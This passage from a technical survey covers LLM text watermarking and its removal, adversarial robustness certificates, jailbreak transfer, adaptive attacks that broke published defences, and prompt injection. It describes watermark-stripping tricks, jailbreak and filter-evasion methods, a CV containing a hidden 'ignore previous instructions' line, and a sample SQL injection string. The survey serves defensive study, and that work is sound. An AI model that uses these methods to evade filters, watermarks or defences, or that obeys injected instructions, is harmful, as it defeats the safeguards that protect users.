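where $\mathrm{Wat}_{sk}$ is the marked model. This is the condition for undetectable backdoors again, with the developer now doing the hiding. Green-list schemes fail it, because someone who requests the same continuation thousands of times can see the frequencies shift. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that any scheme that distorts the model's output distribution is detectable in this sense.

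Christ and colleagues proved that undetectable watermarks exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already assumes that such functions exist. Their method doesn't change the model's choices until the reply contains enough randomness. It then uses that part of the reply as a seed, together with a secret key, to choose later tokens. These choices look random to anyone without the key.

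The scheme's detection guarantee also requires a reply to have enough empirical entropy for its length. The empirical entropy of a reply $x$ is $-\log_2 \Pr[\mathrm{Model}(\text{prompt})=x]$, so a reply that the model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing has 10 bits. A reply that was certain has zero bits and can't carry a mark, since any change to it would be visible.

An undetectable watermark can still be easy to remove. A user can ask the model to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis, which destroys the sequence of tokens the detector relies on. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that this trick defeats their scheme.

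### Removing the mark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argued that the problem goes beyond particular schemes. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the content's quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a small share of the words. They proved that, under two assumptions, strong watermarking is impossible even if the key and the detector are secret.

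One assumption is that the attacker can grade the quality of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a function $Q(x,y)$. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and, repeated many times, can lead from one good reply to almost any other. The attacker changes a few words, keeps the new version if its grade is no lower, and repeats.

The proof relies on the watermark's false-positive rate. A detector that rarely flags unwatermarked text can flag only a small share of all good replies. After enough steps, the attacker's text is practically independent of the key, so the detector is no more likely to flag it than any other good reply. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the original, since a student, for example, only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

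Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging an answer is no harder than writing one. This is plausible for a school essay, but it is only a rule of thumb. The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one correct answer, but no watermark could work there anyway. A long contract is a less clear case, because changing one clause may require matching changes in five others. A series of small edits might then never move far from the original, in which case the theorem would not apply.

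Zhang and colleagues watermarked text from Llama2-7B with three published schemes, including the green list. In their attack, a small model suggested replacements and GPT-3.5 or a trained scoring model judged the results. The average $z$-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, preferred the originals only slightly, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those quality scores cover only successful attacks.

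Undetectable watermarks can exist despite the impossibility theorem, because hiding a mark from users is a different task from stopping them from removing it. The theorem also doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which Zhang and colleagues think can still help developers keep generated text out of training data and make cheating less convenient.

### Watermarks in use

Anthropic started watermarking Claude's text in August 2026. It uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method chooses between suitable next words using numbers derived from a secret key and the few preceding words, instead of ordinary random numbers. Google DeepMind tested its method on part of the live traffic to its Gemini model and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is good evidence about quality, but it is a far weaker test than the definition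 of undetectability requires, because that tester actively searches for the mark.

Anthropic now lists 19 models with text watermarks. On six older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. The detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, media and researchers. It finds only Anthropic's own mark, so a newsroom checking a text for any AI involvement would need access to every provider's detector.

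A positive result is also easy to misread, because the detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate a human draft could give it an AI signature. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too few of the model's word choices to register. A translation carries the mark because the model chose every word.

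There is little independent evidence on how well the deployed watermark works. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested whether an outsider without the key could detect it. He used a published test that asks the model to copy a string of digits and then choose one of four words. If a watermark is active, some digit strings should push the choice in a consistent direction. The test detected the watermark in a small model that he had watermarked himself, but in ten configurations it never detected one in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

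The failure to detect a watermark doesn't show that it was absent. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a sequence of tokens has already occurred. When Desyatirikov changed his own copy to include the prompt when checking for repeats, the test failed to detect the watermark even though it was still active. He doesn't claim that Anthropic's software works this way.

He then redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble a new 40-digit number. On Fable, the probability of the favoured word varied by 0.57 depending on the number, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered on certain numbers, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set beforehand. Anthropic later marked the other two models, and one of them then showed a shift of the same size without any refusals. This suggests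 a watermark, but an unmarked model from another family varied by 0.59 on a similar test.

The audit measured whether an outsider can find the mark, not how much editing it takes to remove it. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the mark and a complete rewrite to destroy it, but gives no detection rates for either. The removal figures from Zhang and colleagues are from 2023 and cover other schemes on a much smaller model.

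### The marking duty under EU law

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format as artificially generated or manipulated. The EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text and lists the amendment as entering into force on 27 July 2026.

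The amendment kept the marking duty and gave some providers more time. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reach the market on or after that date, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026. The European Commission had proposed 2 February 2027 for these older systems, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Content in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a mark, although Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

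Even with a duty to mark generated content, mostly the providers who cooperate will mark it. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it with their own software and leave out the step that adds a watermark. So a reader who finds no mark can't conclude that a person wrote the text.

Article 50 separately requires whoever publishes the content to tell the public about AI use. For text, this duty covers only publications that inform the public on matters of public interest. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* adds that the duty does not apply when a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper could therefore print a properly edited AI-drafted article without a label, even if a detector still found the watermark.

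## Adversarial robustness: from wrong labels to unacceptable text, images and sound

Removing a watermark means editing a model's output, but attackers can also edit its input. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Researchers first studied wrong outputs from classifiers, for which they have a precise theory and some proofs. The theory relies on a correct answer for each input and an agreed way to measure how much an input has changed, and a text generator has neither.

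### Small changes and wrong labels

Suppose a classifier $f$ correctly labels a photograph $x$ as a cat. To the software, the photograph is a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. An attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change. One common norm is the largest change to any pixel. Another, the $\ell_2$ norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, defines a classifier's pointwise robustness at $x$ as the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which a change of size $\varepsilon$ can alter its answer.

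The limit $\varepsilon$ substitutes for human judgement. If people can't see the change, they will still call the picture a cat, so researchers don't have to define a cat. The choice of norm is less obvious for the bank's loan classifier, because researchers would have to decide how £100 of income compares with a missed payment.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) built this attacker into training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise its average error, or loss $L$, on examples $x$ with correct labels $y$. Robust training minimises the loss after the worst permitted change:

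$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation searches for the input change that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to withstand it. A stronger attacker may still find a change that the search missed. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attacker can often reduce a model to random guessing even on tasks where it outperforms people.

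Information systems researchers have their own version of the theory. In *Assessing and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Predictive Analytics*, Li and Chai (2022) proposed a framework for organisations that base decisions on predictive models. They started from technology threat avoidance theory, which explains how people respond to threats to their computers, and built a text classifier called ARText. The framework made the classifier significantly more robust in tests on spam reviews and spam emails. Li and Chai measure the distance to an adversarial sample with a norm. The theory for classifiers still fits their text inputs fairly well because each message has a correct label, spam or not spam.

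### A certificate for classifiers

Many defences that seemed to work later failed against stronger attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offered a guarantee that doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. Their method adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. No change with an $\ell_2$ norm below $R$ can alter the result, where

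$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) \approx -1.28$, so $R = 0.25 \times 2.56 \approx 0.64$. An attacker could change one pixel by 163 steps on a scale of 255, or a hundred pixels by 16 steps each, and the label would stay the same.

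The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. If the attacker moves the image only slightly, the clouds overlap heavily, and no classifier can treat them very differently. The probability of the top label can fall from $p_A$ to no less than

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, this bound reaches 0.5 when $\|\delta\|$ is 0.64. Beyond that point the top label could lose its majority.

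The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks too large to analyse directly. It is also tight, meaning that no one can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. In practice, software has to estimate these probabilities from samples, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

This protection lowers accuracy, because adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images against changes smaller than 0.5, and for 12% against changes smaller than 3. Without any attack, the classifiers used for these two results were right 67% and 44% of the time.

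### No correct answer and no small change

The email assistant could summarise the same message in two ways that differ in every word and are both good, so a guarantee that the output stays the same would protect the wrong property. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) shows this problem when a classifier's certificate is applied to generated text. If the original reply begins with "You", the certificate counts every other first word as a failure. Changing one token also changes the probabilities of all the later ones. The paper, which is about corrupted training data, therefore adds a guarantee that an attacker can't cause a particular harmful output.

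Nor is there an agreed set of small changes to a text. The usual substitute for pixel distance is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines the permitted changes to a text $x$ as

$$\mathcal{B}_r(x) = \{\bar{x} : d_{\text{edit}}(x,\bar{x}) \le r\}.$$

Edit distance is easy to compute, but a small edit to text can easily change the right answer, unlike a small change to pixels. Deleting "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses its meaning, while a polite paraphrase could change every word and keep the meaning.

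Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, identify a more basic difference. An attack on an image classifier must keep the altered image close to the original, because the label should change if the attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A language model is forbidden to give bomb-making instructions whatever the prompt, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to and can search all possible prompts. Some researchers think this makes the defender's job easier, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that a user can break a harmful request into questions that look harmless separately.

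Measuring an attack's success is also harder, because someone has to read a reply to decide whether it is harmful, while wrong labels can simply be counted. Early studies searched replies for set phrases, and most studies now use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues warn that these judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still fail wherever the judge fails. People without expertise also have trouble judging replies, since they can't tell, for example, whether a bomb design would work.

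Rando and colleagues conclude that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. With images, an attacker can compute how to change each pixel, and automated attacks reliably outperform human attackers. Text is made of separate tokens that can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, and skilled people still find attacks that automated searches miss. The attacker may also retrain the language model, a threat that would be pointless to consider in the older theory because anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining it. Suppliers of commercial models often update them without notice, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

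Rando and colleagues argue from case studies and don't measure progress directly. They claim in the paper's full title that the field isn't making any progress, but accept in the text that newer models may generally be harder to attack. They also address the objection that pixel limits were always a toy problem and that researchers have finally moved on to the real one. They answer that the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, so there is little hope of solving the real one, which is vaguer. They want scientific studies to return to narrow, formal problems, but accept looser studies where the danger is clear and immediate.

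### Certificates for language models

Several teams have tried to extend robustness certificates to language models. Most certify a safety detector, which returns "harmful" or "harmless", rather than the text the model writes, so they have in effect turned the problem back into classification.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced a method called erase-and-check. It deletes parts of a prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if any version looks harmful. If an attacker has added a few tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter checks it without the added tokens. The number of versions grows quickly. Checking every way to delete up to three tokens from a 100-token prompt takes 166,751 runs of the filter. Each extra check is also another chance to reject a safe prompt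 by mistake.

SmoothLLM, a later method, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the replies. Its formal certificate, given in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), requires the attacker's added text to be "$k$-unstable", meaning that it stops working once $k$ or more of its characters change. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds, because attacks lose their effect gradually. That paper assumes instead that an altered attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and fits the guarantee to measurements of known attacks. This is more realistic, but a new attack might lose its effect more slowly than the known ones. Cohen and colleagues needed no such assumption, because their theorem limits only the size of the change.

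Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, got closer to the original theorem. One of their methods hides each token with probability $\beta$ before the detector reads the prompt. If an attacker has changed $d$ tokens, the original and altered prompts look identical whenever all $d$ of those tokens happen to be hidden, which has probability $\beta^d$. A detector that flags a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of the original must therefore flag at least

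$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

of the noisy copies of the altered prompt. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and $p_A = 0.995$. Two changed tokens leave a guaranteed share of $0.995 - 0.99 = 0.005$. With three, the formula gives $0.995 - 0.999$, which is negative and guarantees nothing.

Chen and colleagues can use a guaranteed share as low as 0.005 because their alarm goes off at 46 flags in a million. They needed a million samples per prompt to estimate $p_A$. With a related method that replaces tokens at random, a detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful prompts. A detector built on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 tokens in a setting meant to represent text appended to a prompt. That figure counts substitutions within a region of padding, so it isn't a guarantee against arbitrary added text of that length.

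A certified radius much larger than two tokens could be wrong. Chen and colleagues observe that an unsafe request may need only a harmful action and a target. Removing both makes the request harmless, so a detector that still flagged it would be mistaken. If a request contains $K$ pieces of information that are essential to its harmful meaning, the largest sensible radius is $K-1$. On short prompts, their certificates came fairly close to this limit, which they estimated by marking the essential tokens themselves. The radius is therefore small partly because of how language works, which better mathematics would not change.

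Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a more recent certificate, also based on the number of changed tokens, in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They train the model to cope with missing text and report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% under methods that alter characters. The attack figures cover only one kind of automated attack, not people who rephrase a request.

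Conversations weaken these guarantees further. If a model stays safe in each turn with probability at least $p$, whatever the attacker does, it stays safe for $k$ turns with probability at least $p^k$. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* that when $p = 0.95$, the guarantee falls to 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. At this value of $p$, an operator who wanted a 90% guarantee could allow only two turns.

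Liu and colleagues get a better bound by assuming that a safe conversation usually stays far from becoming unsafe. If it keeps most of its safety margin in each turn with probability at least $\beta$ (a different quantity from the hiding probability above), the bound becomes $\beta^k$. With $\beta = 0.98$, that is 0.67 after 20 turns. They also prove that $p^k$ can't be improved in general without some assumption about how conversations develop. But they estimate $\beta$ by sampling, and a sample may miss the worst case. The guarantee also covers only small edits to a set of reference messages, such as changing five characters, whereas attacks that build up over several turns usually work through the meaning of the messages. In tests on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such attacks never pushed measured safety below the certified bound, though the certificate doesn't formally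 apply to them.

### Images and sound

A photograph or a recording is a list of numbers, so an attacker can make tiny adjustments to it, and the distance between the original and the altered version is meaningful again. Vision-language models, which accept pictures and reply in text, therefore share features with both classifiers and chatbots. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026), for example, limits the change to an image to 16, 32 or 64 steps out of 255, includes a setting with no limit, and scores the written replies with two toxicity classifiers.

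Randomised smoothing could in principle work here. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so an engineer could let $f$ be the whole model followed by a judge that labels each reply acceptable or unacceptable, and the radius formula would apply to the picture. But a smoothed classifier returns the most common label across noisy copies of the picture, whereas an assistant has to send a single reply, which may be one of the unacceptable ones. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90% of replies acceptable, the theorem guarantees only that about half remain acceptable when an attacker changes the picture by 0.64. To guarantee 99% against changes of 0.5, the model would need acceptable replies on $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.99) + 1) \approx 99.96\%$ of the noisy copies. The guarantee would also be only as reliable as the judge's labels.

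Early attacks on vision-language models mostly assumed that the attacker had the model's weights. Attackers rarely have the weights of a commercial model, so the risk to such models depends largely on whether attacks transfer, meaning that an image prepared on one model also works on another. Attacks on image classifiers and some text jailbreaks were known to transfer, but the early results for image attacks on vision-language models were weaker. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports that Qi and colleagues' images made other models' replies more toxic without fully jailbreaking them, and that Bailey and colleagues' attempt at transfer failed.

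Schaeffer and colleagues then tested more than 40 open models. They could always find an image that jailbroke the model they were attacking, and a single image could jailbreak eight models at once. But these images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared the same vision or language component. Transfer partly succeeded between models that differed only in some additional training data. A score for harmful and useful replies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight close relatives of a target together brought the target's score near the maximum. They were careful not to claim that transferable attacks don't exist.

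Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that an attack can transfer between models if it works through the input data they share, such as words or pixels, but generally can't if it exploits one model's own internal representation of that data. To test this, they built representation attacks on image classifiers and language models, where transfer is normally possible. These attacks worked on the targeted models but failed on others. They also attacked vision-language models through the shared data, and those attacks did transfer.

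Other results from 2025 make the 2024 finding look less reassuring. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims over 90% success for transferred image attacks on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *ADVEDM* (2025) studied agents that use a vision-language model to act in the physical world, where mistaking one object for another could be dangerous. When its attacks were transferred to commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, their success fell by roughly 20% and 30% but remained notable. Changing what a model perceives in one particular picture seems easier than finding one image that unlocks harmful answers to many requests, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues had tried to do.

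The same definition applies to sound if "invisible" is replaced with "inaudible". However, these experiments used images, and none tested voice assistants or agents that operate a computer by reading its screen. An attacker may control only part of the screen, such as one advertisement on a page. A limit on the total change to the screenshot would describe that attacker poorly, because they can change the advertisement completely but nothing else on the screen.

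### Attackers who know the defence

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. An adaptive attack applies this rule to testing, because its designer knows the defence and tries to defeat it. This idea needs no revision for generative AI, unlike the theory of small changes.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was close to zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used three kinds of automated attack and an online competition with over 500 participants. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

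| Approach | Defence | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added or repeated instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% success |
| Added or repeated instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | success in every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
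| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | defence bypassed in every case |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The defences did much better against fixed attacks. On a standard set of prompt injections, MetaSecAlign let through 2%, and the two defences in the first row let through as little as 1%. A fixed set is misleading because developers can train on similar examples, and real attackers can use different ones.

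Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they tested each one using its own procedure. Their attackers also had generous resources, and those facing detectors could see the detector's confidence score, which members of the public normally can't. On a subset of scenarios, the human participants as a group succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search, but the group's record doesn't show how likely one person would be to succeed. The study is strong evidence that the original tests were too easy, but weaker evidence about how often these defences would fail in ordinary use.

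Chen and colleagues varied only what the attacker knew, which makes their comparison cleaner. They protected Llama-3-8B with a filter that rejects improbable text and tested it with 50 harmful prompts. The protected model refused every prompt when the attack had been prepared on the unprotected model, but none when the attack took the filter into account. They checked the replies for standard refusal phrases and didn't assess how harmful they were, so the result may overstate the real danger.

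Randomised defences did much better in the same experiment, with refusal rates between 62% and 88% across three models. Chen and colleagues don't trust these numbers, because randomness can make successful attacks harder to find without making them rarer. A failed attack gives only an upper limit on a system's robustness, and the certificates give a lower one. For these defences, the two limits are still far apart.

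### What filters can't guarantee

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that under certain conditions no filter can reliably screen out unacceptable content. Their work resembles the work on undetectable backdoors described earlier, and Shafi Goldwasser contributed to both.

Their main theorem is about a filter that reads prompts before they reach the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle in an otherwise ordinary prompt. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

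The result needs several assumptions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in.
- The model is one that Ball and colleagues construct for the proof, and it solves such puzzles and obeys what it finds.

They defend the speed assumption by noting that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of who checks the filter. They admit that their model's behaviour may be contrived. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a related theorem also covers slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time.

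Filters can also read the model's replies. Ball and colleagues show that for any language model there is another, about equally fast, whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computing time than the model. But the theorem also requires a definition of harm that the filter cannot check directly. This is plausible for one of their examples, a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, but much less so for explicit bomb-making instructions. The theorem also doesn't apply to a program that checks whether an email is going outside the company, because the program only has to read the address.

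A filter might rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them. Ball and colleagues connect this kind of filter to watermarking. If a watermark can survive certain kinds of edits, an attacker can use the same technique to make a hidden instruction survive a filter that makes only those edits.

These existence results rule out a guarantee that would cover every possible model, but they don't show that a particular filter fails on a particular commercial model. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make a system safe, which is convincing only if "safe" means provably safe when the model being filtered is untrusted.

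### Raising the cost of an attack

Many developers have the more modest aim of making attacks rarer and harder to carry out. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that layers of imperfect defences have clearly helped to protect users from harmful content, but worry that the same layers make a system too complicated and secret for outsiders to test. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping detectors because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

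Chen and colleagues' attack on the filtered model succeeded on 88% of prompts after 100 rounds of search, with up to 512 candidate texts per round. Raising the limit to 500 rounds, or 256,000 candidates, increased success to 99.3%. Someone with a private copy of the model can run that search unobserved, but sending as many requests to a commercial service would cost money and probably attract attention. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how hard each defence was to break. They argue that if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat a defence in a day, nobody should compare that defence with cryptography, where an attack would need more computation than anyone can perform.

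How much the added effort matters depends on how often the attacker has to repeat it. If an attempt succeeds with probability $q$, an attacker needs $1/q$ attempts on average, so lowering $q$ from 10% to 0.1% raises the number from 10 to 1,000. This helps when each victim requires a new attack and the operator suspends suspicious accounts. It helps much less when one person can publish a prompt that works for everybody, or when a single answer does lasting harm. Similarly, Rando and colleagues think developers may have reduced average failures but have barely improved the worst case.

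The usual attack success rate is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because it records only whether a set of prompts worked. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that two models may refuse the same request even though one was far more likely to give a harmful answer. Suppose one would do so once in a thousand replies and the other once in ten million. A single test would probably show two refusals, but someone who asked the first model a thousand times would have a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer. The paper proposes estimating the probability of a harmful answer directly, by examining a limited set of likely continuations and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The method still needs an evaluator to decide which continuations are harmful.

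## Separating instructions from data

Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were designed to stop prompt injection. Older software also let data run as commands, until engineers built the separation between instructions and data into the systems themselves, so that programs did not have to detect attacks.

### Two repairs that worked

A conventional computer keeps programs and their data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow attack, the attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and the processor may then run the attacker's bytes as code. A rule called W⊕X prevents this by allowing a region of memory to be writable or executable, but never both. The attacker can still get bytes into memory, but the processor will not run them. It checks a hardware marker, the no-execute (NX) bit, regardless of what the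 bytes contain.

This repair came late and was not enough on its own. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) traces the flaw to the 1970s and dates AMD's NX bit to 2003. Attackers could still misuse code that was already in memory, so engineers also needed randomised memory layouts and, eventually, programming languages that prevent overflows.

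The repair for SQL injection is cleaner. Suppose the bank's website looks up loans by pasting a surname into a database query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM loans WHERE surname = '[input]'
```

If someone types `Smith' OR '1'='1` as the surname, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM loans WHERE surname = 'Smith' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after "Smith" ends the surname, and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer's loans. With a prepared statement, also known as a parameterized query, the program first sends the query with a placeholder:

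```sql
SELECT * FROM loans WHERE surname = ?
```

The database parses this and fixes its structure, with a single condition on the surname. The program then supplies the input. The database looks for a customer whose surname is the entire string `Smith' OR '1'='1`, and finds nobody.

A related principle is to check input before processing it. In the strictest version of this, the programmer writes a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines exactly which strings are valid, and the program rejects everything else. A grammar for dates might require four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits, so it would accept "2026-10-07" and reject a fragment of SQL. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) counts checking inputs against explicit criteria among the core principles for building secure systems from unreliable parts. But a grammar for surnames has to allow the apostrophe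 in O'Brien, the same character that made the attack on the bank possible, so the bank would still need the prepared statement.

### One stream of tokens

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, describes a recruitment tool that asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The database in the earlier example has separate routines for parsing a command and comparing a value, but a language model handles both kinds of text only by predicting the next token.

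The developer can put markers around the CV and tell the model not to obey anything between them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says these measures are useful but don't create a hard security boundary. The NX bit controls what the processor can do, whereas a marker in a prompt is more input, and the model's response to it depends on training.

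*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers some evidence about why models disregard the markers. It measured how models internally represent the source of a text and found that style mattered more than the label, so a command on a web page written like a user's request was represented much like a real one. The paper tested this by inserting fabricated reasoning that models mistook for their own. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, and almost never without the forgery. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produced any tokens, also predicted whether an attack would work.

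Checking emails against a grammar wouldn't help. It works for the date and the sender's address, but people can write anything in the body, so the grammar would have to accept any text. English also doesn't mark commands. "Please confirm that you got this" could be addressed to the user or to the assistant, or could be a quotation. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave a small model some emails to summarise and told it never to act on requests inside them. One email, from a colleague named Daniel who wasn't attempting an attack, asked for a confirmation, and the model called the function to send one.

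Pant and colleagues argue that no amount of training can guarantee separation in a model of this kind. Suppose an ideal observer sees a model's internal representation $Z$ of some text and has to guess whether the source was trusted. If both kinds of source are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{\star} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\left(P_{Z\mid \text{trusted}}, P_{Z\mid \text{untrusted}}\right)\right).$$

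The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations, and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. At 0.98, even an ideal observer trying to tell them apart is wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text enters the same calculations that produce refusals and tool calls, and that a finite amount of training can't cover the unlimited ways of encoding a message.

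The argument is weaker than it appears. In the first layer of an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same representation whoever wrote it, so the representations of trusted and untrusted text are certain to overlap. Later layers also use context, and Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the overlap continues there. They also set a strict standard: re-encoding an untrusted message without changing its meaning must never affect a refusal or a tool call. A model could fail that standard without an attacker gaining anything. The theorem does not cover systems that process the two kinds of text separately or let outside software authorise actions. For other systems, it rules out a perfect guarantee but does not show how often they fail.

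Still, a small error rate matters more here than in an ordinary prediction task. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, ask readers to imagine building memory protection on an NX bit that worked only with some probability. If a check denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers will look for the 1% of cases where it fails.

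### Instructions an agent should follow

Even a perfect marker for data would not tell an agent which instructions to follow, because people want agents to follow some of the instructions they find in data. Databases don't have this problem, since nobody wants a surname to run as a command. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of tool documentation, which an agent has to follow to use the tool. They also describe a user who asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and reasonably summarises both.

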